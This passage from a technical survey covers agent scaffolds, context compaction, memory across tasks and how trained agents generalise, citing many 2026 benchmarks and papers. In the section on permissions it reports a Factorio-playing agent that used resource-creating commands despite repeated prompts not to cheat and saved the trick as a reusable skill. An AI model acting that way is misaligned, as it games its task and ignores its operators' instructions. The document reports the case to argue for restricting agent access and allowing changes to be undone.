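A log file of 50,000 tokens would take up as much space as 19 of those turns. A million-token window, like the one Xiaomi gave MiMo, would hold 380 turns.

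The cost grows faster than the history, because the scaffold sends the whole history again with every call. If the prompt starts with $B$ tokens and grows by $r$ per turn, the total input over $n$ turns is

$$nB + r\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

For the 100 turns above, this comes to about 14 million tokens. A job with five times as many turns, in a window large enough to hold it, would need 330 million, which is 23 times as much input. Providers can reduce the computation by storing the model's intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, but a standard model still has to draw on all the earlier tokens to process each new one.

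Models also use long prompts less well than short ones. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5 on three kinds of task, with inputs from about 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5 did well at finding a single phrase in unrelated text, even in long inputs. Its scores fell at much shorter lengths on OOLONG, which requires the model to classify almost every line and combine the results. It did worst on OOLONG-Pairs, which depends on almost every pair of lines; a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. On that task, it scored 0.1 out of 100 with 32,000 tokens of input, less than an eighth of its context window.

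Recalling a file name is like finding the phrase, but checking whether a new edit conflicts with any of 80 earlier ones is more like the tasks in OOLONG. The context window may therefore stop being useful to an agent well before it is full.

Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, describe a similar problem in office work. Their example is an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork, with days of waiting between steps. They write that a model that resumes with the full history often "remembers" approvals that nobody gave. Their article is a Google tutorial for Google's own agent software and has no measurements, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

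Some people expect larger windows to solve the problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh describes their argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a model might learn a job just as well if those six months fitted in its window. At the rate in the example, an agent that took 100 turns an hour for 1,000 hours, or about six months of work, would produce 260 million tokens. That is nearly a thousand times GPT-5's window, and the model would also have to make good use of what happened in the first week.

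### Summaries by fixed rule

The simplest form of compaction leaves the timing and the method to the scaffold:

1. After each tool result, the scaffold counts the tokens in the history.
2. When the count passes a limit that the developer chose, the scaffold sends the history to a model with a standing instruction to summarise it.
3. The scaffold discards the history and builds a new prompt from the standing instructions, the user's request and the summary.
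4. The agent chooses its next action from the new prompt.

If the summaries are 10,000 tokens long, each new window in the example lasts 96 turns, and a 500-turn job needs five compactions. The total input falls from 330 million tokens to about 72 million, including the calls that write the summaries.

Compaction loses detail because each summary replaces about 250,000 tokens with 10,000. If a fact has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving all five is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Later summaries can't restore a lost fact, because the model that writes them sees only the previous summary of the earlier work.

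Developers can protect facts they know will matter. Saboo and Dong recommend storing the state of the job explicitly, apart from the conversation. In their example, the scaffold could keep a field recording whether the employee has signed the documents, so that no summary could change it. This suits a process whose steps are known in advance. It helps less with debugging, where nobody knows at the start which of 40 error messages will matter.

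### Training a model to write its own notes

A model can also learn from experience what to keep. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* and its follow-up train agents to use ordinary files as their memory. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), a long task works like this:

1. The agent works with normal command-line tools in a folder that lasts for the whole task.
2. When the context gets close to its limit, the model has to write a continuation file of limited length, describing the state of the task.
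3. Once the file is valid, the scaffold clears the context.
4. The new context contains only the location of the file, so the model has to open it to find out what it was doing.

The scaffold still decides when to clear the context, but the model decides what to write and what to read back. In RL, the final reward can train those decisions in the same way as any other, because the notes are text the model wrote. If clearing divides a rollout into $K$ stretches, the policy gradient becomes

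$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(\tau)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in M_k}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

$M_k$ is the set of tokens the model wrote in stretch $k$, including the notes at its end, and $h_i$ is the text in the window when the model wrote token $i$.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a repair, and the scaffold clears the context once in each. In two attempts, the model writes in its notes that upgrading a certain package broke the login page, so after the context is cleared it avoids the upgrade and passes the tests. In the other two, it leaves this out of its notes, tries the upgrade again and runs out of time. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the successful attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. This makes the model more likely to include the warning about the package in future notes, without anyone having to label it as important.

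Irrelevant sentences in the successful notes also become more likely. This is the same credit assignment problem as before, over a longer gap. The citations in Yin and colleagues' Self-Credit address part of it.

Training tasks have to require memory, or the model gains nothing by learning to use it. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) includes a shopping environment that splits each task into six sessions and clears the transcript between them. Later purchases depend on the customer's requirements and earlier choices. Its coding environment has 11,218 repair tasks from 93 projects, in which the diagnosis, edits and test results may fall in different contexts. The follow-up dropped the web research environment because it was heavy to run and hard to improve with RL. It also replaced RL with distillation from a teacher model on the student's own attempts.

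Commercial developers, including GLM-5.2's, also train models across compaction. A better score after such training doesn't prove that the summaries improved, since the model may have become better at the work between them. A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, but mask the summary tokens when training one of them. If the other copy scored higher, the difference would come from learning what to write in the summaries.

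### Keeping the text outside the window

Zhang and colleagues avoid summaries altogether. In a *recursive language model* (RLM), the scaffold stores the long text as a variable in a Python session, and the model examines it by writing code:

1. The scaffold tells the model how long the text is, shows it a short piece from the beginning and explains how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code, which might search the text for a word or cut it into slices.
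3. The code can also call a language model on each slice, inside a loop if necessary, and store the answers in new variables.
4. The scaffold runs the code and adds only a short extract of any printed output to the model's history.
5. The loop ends when the model puts its answer into a variable called Final.

Step 3 lets the model process far more text than fits in its context window. A loop of 1,000 calls, each on a slice of 10,000 tokens, covers ten million tokens, but only a few lines enter the main model's window. The answers can also be longer than the window, because the code assembles them.

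The researchers compared this with several alternatives on four benchmarks. CodeQA has questions about large programs, and this version of BrowseComp-Plus supplies 1,000 documents for each research question. The scores below are out of 100. All results are from GPT-5 except Claude Code's, which are from Claude Opus 4.1.

| Method | CodeQA (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
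|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, text in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

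The comparison with compaction is more limited than it looks. The OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs inputs fit in GPT-5's window, and compaction's scores and costs were close to those of GPT-5 alone, so there was probably nothing to compact. On the two benchmarks that overflow the window, the RLM with one level of calls beat compaction by 4 and 21 points. To save money, the researchers had the small GPT-5-nano write the summaries, while the RLM's calls went to the larger GPT-5-mini. A better summariser might have closed some of the gap.

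Most of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus seems to come from keeping the text outside the context window. The score of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, rose from 0 to 94 when it received the documents as a file instead of in its prompt, which was higher than the score of every version of the RLM. Calls to other models mattered more on OOLONG-Pairs, where they raised the RLM's score from 43.9 to 76.0.

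The RLM cost less than compaction on CodeQA, averaging $0.11 per question compared with $1.31, but more on BrowseComp-Plus, at $0.99 compared with $0.57. Some runs cost far more than average because the model struggled to find an answer, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the number of calls could grow very quickly. The method also depends on the model writing correct code. With Qwen3-Coder, which made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, a second level of calls lowered the OOLONG score from 48 to 26.

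Training also helps. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 selected RLM runs by a much larger model on unrelated tasks. Its scores as an RLM rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast. They separately used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find two passages in 64,000 tokens of text, and the skill carried over to finding eight passages in a million tokens.

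These experiments all start with a long existing text. An agent's own history grows as it works, and in the version tested, the main model's actions still accumulate in its context window. Zhang and colleagues mention that a scaffold could move that history into a variable as well. The results therefore support using RLMs to read huge inputs, but are weaker evidence that RLMs would help an agent remember why it rejected a design 300 turns ago.

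### What summaries lose

*GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in a Grand Theft Auto game, gives examples of information lost in compaction. Kimi K3 correctly identified a goal on a rooftop, but after compaction it pursued a driving goal instead, and later its summary no longer contained the original goal. Compaction can also preserve errors along with correct information. GLM-5.3-Flash confused two markers on the map and carried the mistake into later decisions. In some cases, longer histories with summaries helped. GPT-6 Astra, for example, retained the information that one approach to a motorcycle was blocked and tried another.

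Researchers can measure the overall damage from lost information by hiding one kind of it from an agent and seeing how far the score falls. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) did this on 40 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. When its scaffold hid the record of established progress from the main agent, the success rate fell from 22.5% to 17.5%. That is a difference of only two tasks and could be chance. The drop in the partial-credit score, from 55.9 to 44.0, is more convincing because that score counts progress on all 40 tasks. Without the record, the agent had to recover or redo earlier results before it could continue.

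Another approach is to reset the agent's environment partway through a task. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested this on long data-analysis tasks, comparing accuracy on the later turns with and without a reset. The reset raised accuracy on tasks where the uninterrupted agent did badly and lowered it where the agent did well. This makes sense if a reset removes errors as well as useful work, and it fits the finding that models tend to keep making mistakes once they have made some. But some of the pattern would appear by chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the results of the uninterrupted runs. A task that went unusually badly in one run will probably go better in the next, with or without a reset.

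### From one task to the next

Training and testing usually give the agent a fresh start for every task, and GRPO depends on this to compare attempts. GAIA2, a benchmark for digital assistants, simulates applications such as email, calendars and shops. According to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), changes last within a scenario, but each scenario starts with its own state. In real use, an assistant's drafts and mistakes from one day would still be there the next.

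Romain Froger and colleagues studied this difference in *No Reset* (2026). According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they built versions of GAIA2 and the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in which the conversation, files and earlier actions carry over from task to task. Agents that did well on separate tasks were noticeably less reliable on these versions. Training on sequences of tasks (Seq-RL) made them more reliable, and the improvement extended to other kinds of task without further training. This account is second-hand and gives no figures for the decline or the recovery, so it supports only the direction of both effects.

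A small example shows why training on sequences of tasks could help. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at two programming tasks in a row. It passes the first task every time, but in two attempts it leaves a test server running, which makes the second task fail. RL on the first task alone gives all four attempts a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the server. If the reward is instead the total for both tasks, the attempts earn 2, 2, 1 and 1, and GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to the attempts that shut the server down and −1 to the others. The update therefore favours shutting it down. But each attempt takes longer, and the reward has to cover even more decisions.

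*CRONOS* (2026) trained robot-control models with and without resetting the scene between tasks, then tested them on four tasks in a row. The two training methods gave about equal results on the first task. On the second, the OpenVLA model succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after training with them. SpatialVLA's rates were 33% and 18%. On the fourth, training without resets nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. Robot arms are only loosely comparable to software agents, but for both, an earlier task changes the starting point of the next, whether by knocking over a cup or cluttering an inbox.

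Ordinary RL can even make it harder for an agent to switch tasks. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task with a different one and checked whether it still chose the action that suited the old task. In all three environments, ordinary RL made this more likely. It also reduced the model's attention to the task description. Additional training that contrasted different tasks reduced the problem. An agent trained on only one task per rollout gets little reward for checking whether the task has changed.

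Yanxi Chen and six colleagues (2026) train an agent on long rollouts that alternate between solving a task and updating the agent's notes about its environment. Reinforcement learning can then reward an update for its effect on later tasks. During use, the agent learns by changing its notes, while its parameters stay the same.

Such notes help only if they survive compaction and restarts. *Continual-ARC* (2026) ran three agent scaffolds through a series of tasks in one unbroken conversation. The agents improved on recurring tasks, but every compaction or restart erased those gains, and two of the scaffolds got worse as the context grew. The researchers therefore opened a new conversation for each task and let the agents keep only what they had saved to files.

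The value of carrying notes forward also depends on how much time the agent has. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), when time was short, research agents that kept their work from earlier tasks had the largest advantage over agents that started fresh. With more time, the fresh agents partly caught up. The agents that kept earlier work sometimes applied an old lesson to a new task where it didn't hold, and limited their search to options that fit it.

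Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, question how reliable the gains from such memory are. They tested two methods that build up written notes over a series of tasks, repeating the runs and shuffling the task order. Results varied a lot between runs, and the improvement depended heavily on the order. Earlier studies had often used default orders that happened to work as a curriculum, which an agent wouldn't get in ordinary use.

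Even good notes can go out of date. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (2026) tested stored instructions before and after changes to the environment. Instructions that had helped before a change could afterwards lower task performance by more than 10 percentage points, compared with having no instructions, or raise the cost of the work by nearly 40%. The paper proposes saving checks from successful runs and repeating them later. If a changed result contradicts the instructions, the software repairs the affected part, and rebuilds the instructions if that isn't enough. This raised accuracy by up to 67 points compared with using the outdated instructions.

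## How much of the surrounding software has training replaced?

Models are now trained to make most of the decisions that scaffolds made for them in 2023, such as what to do next and how to respond to an error. However good models become, other software will still have to run commands, store text between calls and limit what an agent can access, because a language model only outputs text.

### The jobs of a scaffold

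| Job | Who does it in 2026 | Could training take over the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Mostly the model, sometimes prompted to keep a to-do list | Yes |
| Retrying after an error | The model chooses the repair; the scaffold reports the error and stops commands that hang | No |
| Choosing tools | The model picks from the tools the scaffold offers | Only in part, since someone has to provide the tools |
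| Memory | The model writes notes; the scaffold stores them and builds the next prompt | Only in part, since each call starts from the prompt alone |
| Running code | The computer | No |
| Permissions | The operator sets them and the computer system enforces them | No |

BabyAGI needed two extra prompts to create tasks and put them in order. A current model does this while it works, as in the auth.ts example. Some scaffolds still prompt the model for a written plan. METR (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex instruct the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Planning doesn't always help. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

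Models now also do most of their own retrying. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pairs of runs, with each pair running the same model on the same task in two different scaffolds. At 192 points, something had failed and the agent could respond, and in 180 of them the model started the response without prompting from the scaffold. Most often it diagnosed the problem or wrote a targeted fix, and this worked in 116 of 133 cases.

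But a model can only respond to a failure that shows up in its input. One of the scaffolds, PI, sets no default time limit on commands. In 34 runs across two benchmarks, the agent's last command never returned, so the model received no error message and never got another turn. The other scaffolds stop such commands by default.

Permissions are the clearest case of a job that has to stay outside the model. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent playing Factorio, a game about building factories. The agent discovered commands that could create resources directly inside its machines, used them despite repeated prompts not to cheat, and saved the trick as a reusable skill. Training might make a model less likely to do this, but blocking the commands would make it impossible. The paper recommends giving agents only the access they need.

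### Simple scaffolds against elaborate ones

SWE-agent, a coding agent, came out in 2024. In 2025 its developers asked how simple such software could become, and built mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code. It runs the usual agent loop and gives the model a command line but no other tools. They say scaffolds used to be complicated because earlier models were good at chatting but not much else, and needed the extra software to do useful work.

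With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent's short loop solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems that people had reported in public software projects. That is five points below the 70% Anthropic had reported for the same model in its own unpublished scaffold. Later models scored higher without a more elaborate loop. SWE-agent's developers report 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.0% and GPT-5.4 at 78.2%.

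These scores need to be discounted somewhat. After an audit in February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Vals AI has archived its results. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of the solved problems reflect weak tests or solutions that had leaked into the training data. Leaks could also make scaffolds look less useful than they are, because a model that has memorized the fix needs little help finding it.

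METR measured time horizons on its own tasks rather than on that benchmark. It used its general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models. METR's ReAct scaffold is a plain loop, much like the 2022 method. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals.

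| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | How often the developer's scaffold came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% of resamples |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% of resamples |

The percentages come from bootstrapping, in which an analyst repeatedly draws random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the comparison each time. For Opus 4.5, each side came out ahead in about half of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex looked somewhat worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

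This doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good at everything. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR also thinks small changes, such as instructions not to give up early, might have helped both products moderately.

Extra features can also make a model perform worse. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, found that Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's Claude Agent framework than without it. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that the framework encouraged the model to start many subagents, helpers that work on parts of the task, before it understood the environment. The subagents filled the model's context with irrelevant material, and the model later made up some of the details it needed.

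### The same model in different scaffolds

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of scaffold still matters. They tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. They set reasoning effort to high in every scaffold and kept each benchmark's time limits the same for all models and scaffolds. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the hardest benchmark, a set of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

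| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 11.1 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 28.6 |
| Claude Code or Codex | 49.2 | 55.6 | – |

Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but solved only half as many tasks as GPT in PI. With one scored run per task, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/63}$, or 6 percentage points. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could therefore be chance, but its drop from 36 solved tasks in OpenHands to 19 in PI is much harder to explain that way. The differences were smaller on the general terminal tasks of TUA-Bench, where GPT scored between 61% and 66% in every scaffold.

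PI offers little besides a few tools, which suited GPT because GPT set its own time limits on most commands. Kimi often left out a required part of its tool requests and did better in openJiuwen, which has more safeguards. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi had kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but sent the same faulty edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before any code was written. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

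More software didn't reliably improve results. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. The best scaffold also changed from one benchmark to another for every model except Kimi, so a developer can't choose a scaffold from a general ranking.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

The largest reported differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, where an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. There are 25 public games and a separate semi-private set, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses for verified scores.

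ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model on the same semi-private games with two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
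|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The adapter let the model keep what it had already worked out, but supplied no strategy or knowledge of the games. With it, the model needed far less effort to play well. A bigger budget can't explain the gap, because the adapter runs cost less at every effort level. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is nearly as large.

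OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's software. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The original software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

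OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models with both settings. The Standard harness therefore removes something the model learned to rely on, and this mismatch may explain some of the gap. The Standard result is still valid as a measure of how well a model performs when it has to write down everything it will need later, and the shared interface allows comparisons between companies. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison with Sol's verified 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%, not its 99.9%.

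The results for Claude Opus 5 are harder to compare. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16% at high reasoning effort. Prime Intellect, a company that develops training software, reports 95.5% for the same model in its Prime Agent scaffold. But according to Agentpedia, a site about AI agents, that was the company's best single run on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in ARC Prize's verified test, so the public games are probably easier. Nobody matched the budgets of the two Opus 5 runs, and Karten and colleagues say the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffold.

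Prime Agent builds on the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues. The model works in a Python session that stays open for the whole job, and it can search its full history from there. For ARC-AGI-3, the model also received a prompt for working autonomously, but it had to devise its own strategy.

Another part, Continual Harness, lets the agent change its own scaffold while it works:

1. The agent, or a separate call to a model, reviews what has happened so far.
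2. It proposes a change to the stored instructions, facts, reusable programs or descriptions of subagents.
3. The software applies the change between turns and records the reason for it.
4. The next prompt includes the selected entries, and an operator can restore an earlier version if a change was harmful.

The model's parameters stay the same throughout. This was also how the Factorio agent preserved its cheat, so the ability to undo changes matters.

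NVIDIA used different software, AVO, and reached 100% with Opus 5 on the public games. AVO carries earlier results and reasoning forward, and a supervisor redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA warns against attributing the rise from 30% to AVO, since the reasoning settings and the rest of the setup also differed.

Knowledge of particular games can also greatly raise scores on the public ones. Agno, which sells agent software, raised Gemini 3.7 Flash from 37% to 96% on public games by giving it another model's notes about them. Nothing suggests that Prime Intellect or NVIDIA did this. The safest conclusion is that Opus 5 can play almost all the public games in a suitable scaffold, but how much the scaffold contributes is unknown.

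### Training inside one scaffold

When developers train an agent with RL, the scaffold is part of its environment. It determines the format of tool requests, the wording of error messages and how much history the model gets. With a fixed scaffold $S$, training maximises

$$J_S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi_\theta,\,S)}[R(\tau)]$$

When a user runs the model in a different scaffold $S'$, the model's average reward is $J_{S'}(\theta)$, which training never measured. Suppose the training scaffold accepts an edit only if the request has fields named "path" and "content". Requests with other names return an error and tend to lead to failure, so training makes them less likely. After thousands of rollouts, the model may write "path" and "content" even when another scaffold's instructions ask for "file" and "text".

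In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details matter. They rewrote the descriptions of a set of tools in up to 32 ways, while keeping the 2,748 tasks and the available actions the same. One version combined many tools into one, with an extra setting to choose the action, and another renamed the tools. Software translated every request back into the original action, so any difference in success came from the interface.

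Across all models and versions, success ranged from 0% to 97%, and even for the two commercial models it varied by 32 points. Merging all the tools in a domain lowered success by a median of 19 points, whereas splitting tools up did little harm. Some versions split one action into several dependent requests, which adds work as well as changing the format, but merging leaves each action as a single request.

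The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on the original tool descriptions alone, by imitation or RL, left most of the problem in place. RL on a mixture of versions reduced it without lowering the original score. The improvement extended to new combinations of the changes used in training, but not to new kinds of change.

RL may still be more flexible than imitation. In an example from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained by imitation tended to call tools by their old names after the names had changed. A model trained with RL sometimes used the new names correctly, but in other cases it used the old ones too.

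A model that has already trained in one scaffold can also have little to gain from more training there. Li and colleagues' system, Polar, runs RL through existing scaffolds without changing them. The same model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own developer, and 22.6 points in Codex. The model had probably already adapted to Qwen Code, so its gain in Codex may partly come from learning to use Codex, which wouldn't help someone using a different scaffold.

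Models often don't do best in their developers' own products, as they should if dependence on the training scaffold were the whole explanation. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst in DeepSeek's scaffold on two of the three benchmarks. But Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two. Developers may train in several scaffolds, or in one that differs from the product they sell. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a newer model's abilities carried over well when DeepSeek tested it in eight configurations of six scaffold families. This is a developer's account of its own model, but the test kept the model and the tasks the same.

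### Will stronger models outgrow their scaffolds?

Some evidence suggests that training has already replaced part of what special scaffolds do. In 2025, the best recursive language model far outscored Claude Code on OOLONG-Pairs. In Karten and colleagues' tests a year later, Opus 5 scored 92.2 out of 100 in Claude Code and 92.9 in Prime Agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.5 in Codex and 91.1 in Prime Agent. The special scaffold's advantage had almost disappeared for these two models, although Claude Code and Codex had also changed in the meantime. GLM-5.2 still gained a lot, from 55.6 in Pi to 87.4 in Prime Agent.

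Scores with ARC Prize's minimal software have also risen quickly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5% in June. Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. In March, Symbolica (2026), a company with its own agent software, had claimed an unverified 36% for Opus 4.6 on the public games, compared with 0.25% without that software. GPT-6 Astra beat that score six months later with only minimal software, and probably on harder games.

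Other evidence suggests stronger models make new kinds of scaffold worthwhile. Astra built its own tools for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. A weaker model would probably benefit much less from the same setup, just as extra levels of calls had hurt Qwen3-Coder. Karten, Zhang and Thomas argue in the launch post for Prime Agent that scaffolds designed for older models now limit newer ones, because the models have to work around fixed tool formats and compaction.

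The two views mostly concern different kinds of software. Code that makes a decision for the model becomes unnecessary once training improves that decision, and may then do harm, as the OpenHands rule did when it ended Kimi's run. Code that gives the model somewhere to store information or run programs can become more valuable, because a stronger model can use it in more ways. ARC-AGI-3 supports this point, but the case for it is weaker in ordinary work. In Prime Intellect's tests of automated AI research, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Yet across the three models tested, the final results differed little between scaffolds compared with the noise between runs.

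Karten and colleagues think that models leave many of Prime Agent's functions unused because they were never trained to use them, and expect developers to train models and scaffolds together. That would make it even harder to tell how much of an agent's ability comes from the model, which Chen and colleagues already list as an unsolved question. To test directly whether scaffolds are temporary aids, researchers could run several generations of models in the same simple and elaborate scaffolds, on hidden tasks and with equal budgets. If scaffolds are temporary, the advantage of the elaborate ones should shrink with each generation.

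## Do trained agents cope in settings they were not trained for?

An agent can meet three kinds of unfamiliar setting. A *new instance* is another example of a task it has practised, such as a failing test in a program it has never opened. A *new interface* offers the same actions through different tools, names or formats. A *new kind of task* has goals or rules that were not in its training, and in the hardest cases the agent has to discover them. People often treat evidence about one kind of setting as evidence about all three. Trained agents handle new instances well and new interfaces unevenly, and there is little controlled evidence that practice on one kind of task helps much with another.

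### Imitation and RL on altered tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) with RL on tasks that changed slightly between training and testing. They first used imitation to train an 11-billion-parameter Meta model that accepts text and images. They then continued with either more imitation or RL, using the same amount of computing for each.

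In one task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model got four cards and had to write an equation that used each card's value once and equalled 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In one test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, V-IRL, the model had to follow written directions through real city streets. It practised with compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left".

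Both tasks had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, the researchers also trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities. The table gives the percentage scores on the changed tasks. For the relative directions, the score is the percentage of single steps that were correct.

| Change | Kind of unfamiliarity | Before | After more imitation | After RL |
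|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | New instance, with one altered rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | New instance, with one altered rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Relative directions, text | New interface | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Relative directions, images | New interface | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | New instance | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities | New instance | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

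In all six tests, imitation made the model worse and RL made it better, but the changes to the tasks were narrow. The relative directions were a handful of new words for the same movements, and the new card values altered one rule that the model could read in its prompt. No test changed the goal or required the model to discover a rule. Understanding AI concludes from this work that RL gives a model a better chance of learning general principles for unfamiliar situations, which goes well beyond changes to card colours and direction words. The gains also weren't always large, since the RL model still failed 85% of the text card games with new values.

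RL's advantage also depended on how many times the model could check its answer and how much imitation training it had already had. A checker told the model whether its equation was right, and the model could then try again. RL improved the score on the changed card game by only 0.48 points with one check per problem, but by 5.99 with ten. Without initial imitation training, every RL run failed because the model's rambling answers could not earn a reward. RL also could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much imitation training.

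*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes, however, that imitating a stronger model can match or even beat RL in some settings. The outcome probably depends heavily on what the examples contain.

### When the tools change

Renaming a single action can make an agent trained by imitation issue invalid commands. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) renamed WebShop's "click" command to "press". The agent kept writing "click", although the environment listed only "find" and "press" as valid. In ALFWorld, it kept writing "go to" after the command had become "navigate to", even after repeated error messages. Models without this training almost never used the old names, so the training had caused the problem.

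RL reduces this kind of dependence but does not remove it. Liu and colleagues, who varied the tool descriptions, also measured how much of the improvement from training carried over to subject areas left out of training. On one group of tasks, 43% of the gain from imitation carried over, compared with 65% of the gain from RL. On the other group, the figures were 67% and 71%. On four existing benchmarks, RL with a mixture of interface versions added 3.0 points on the versions used in training, but only 0.3 points on the rest.

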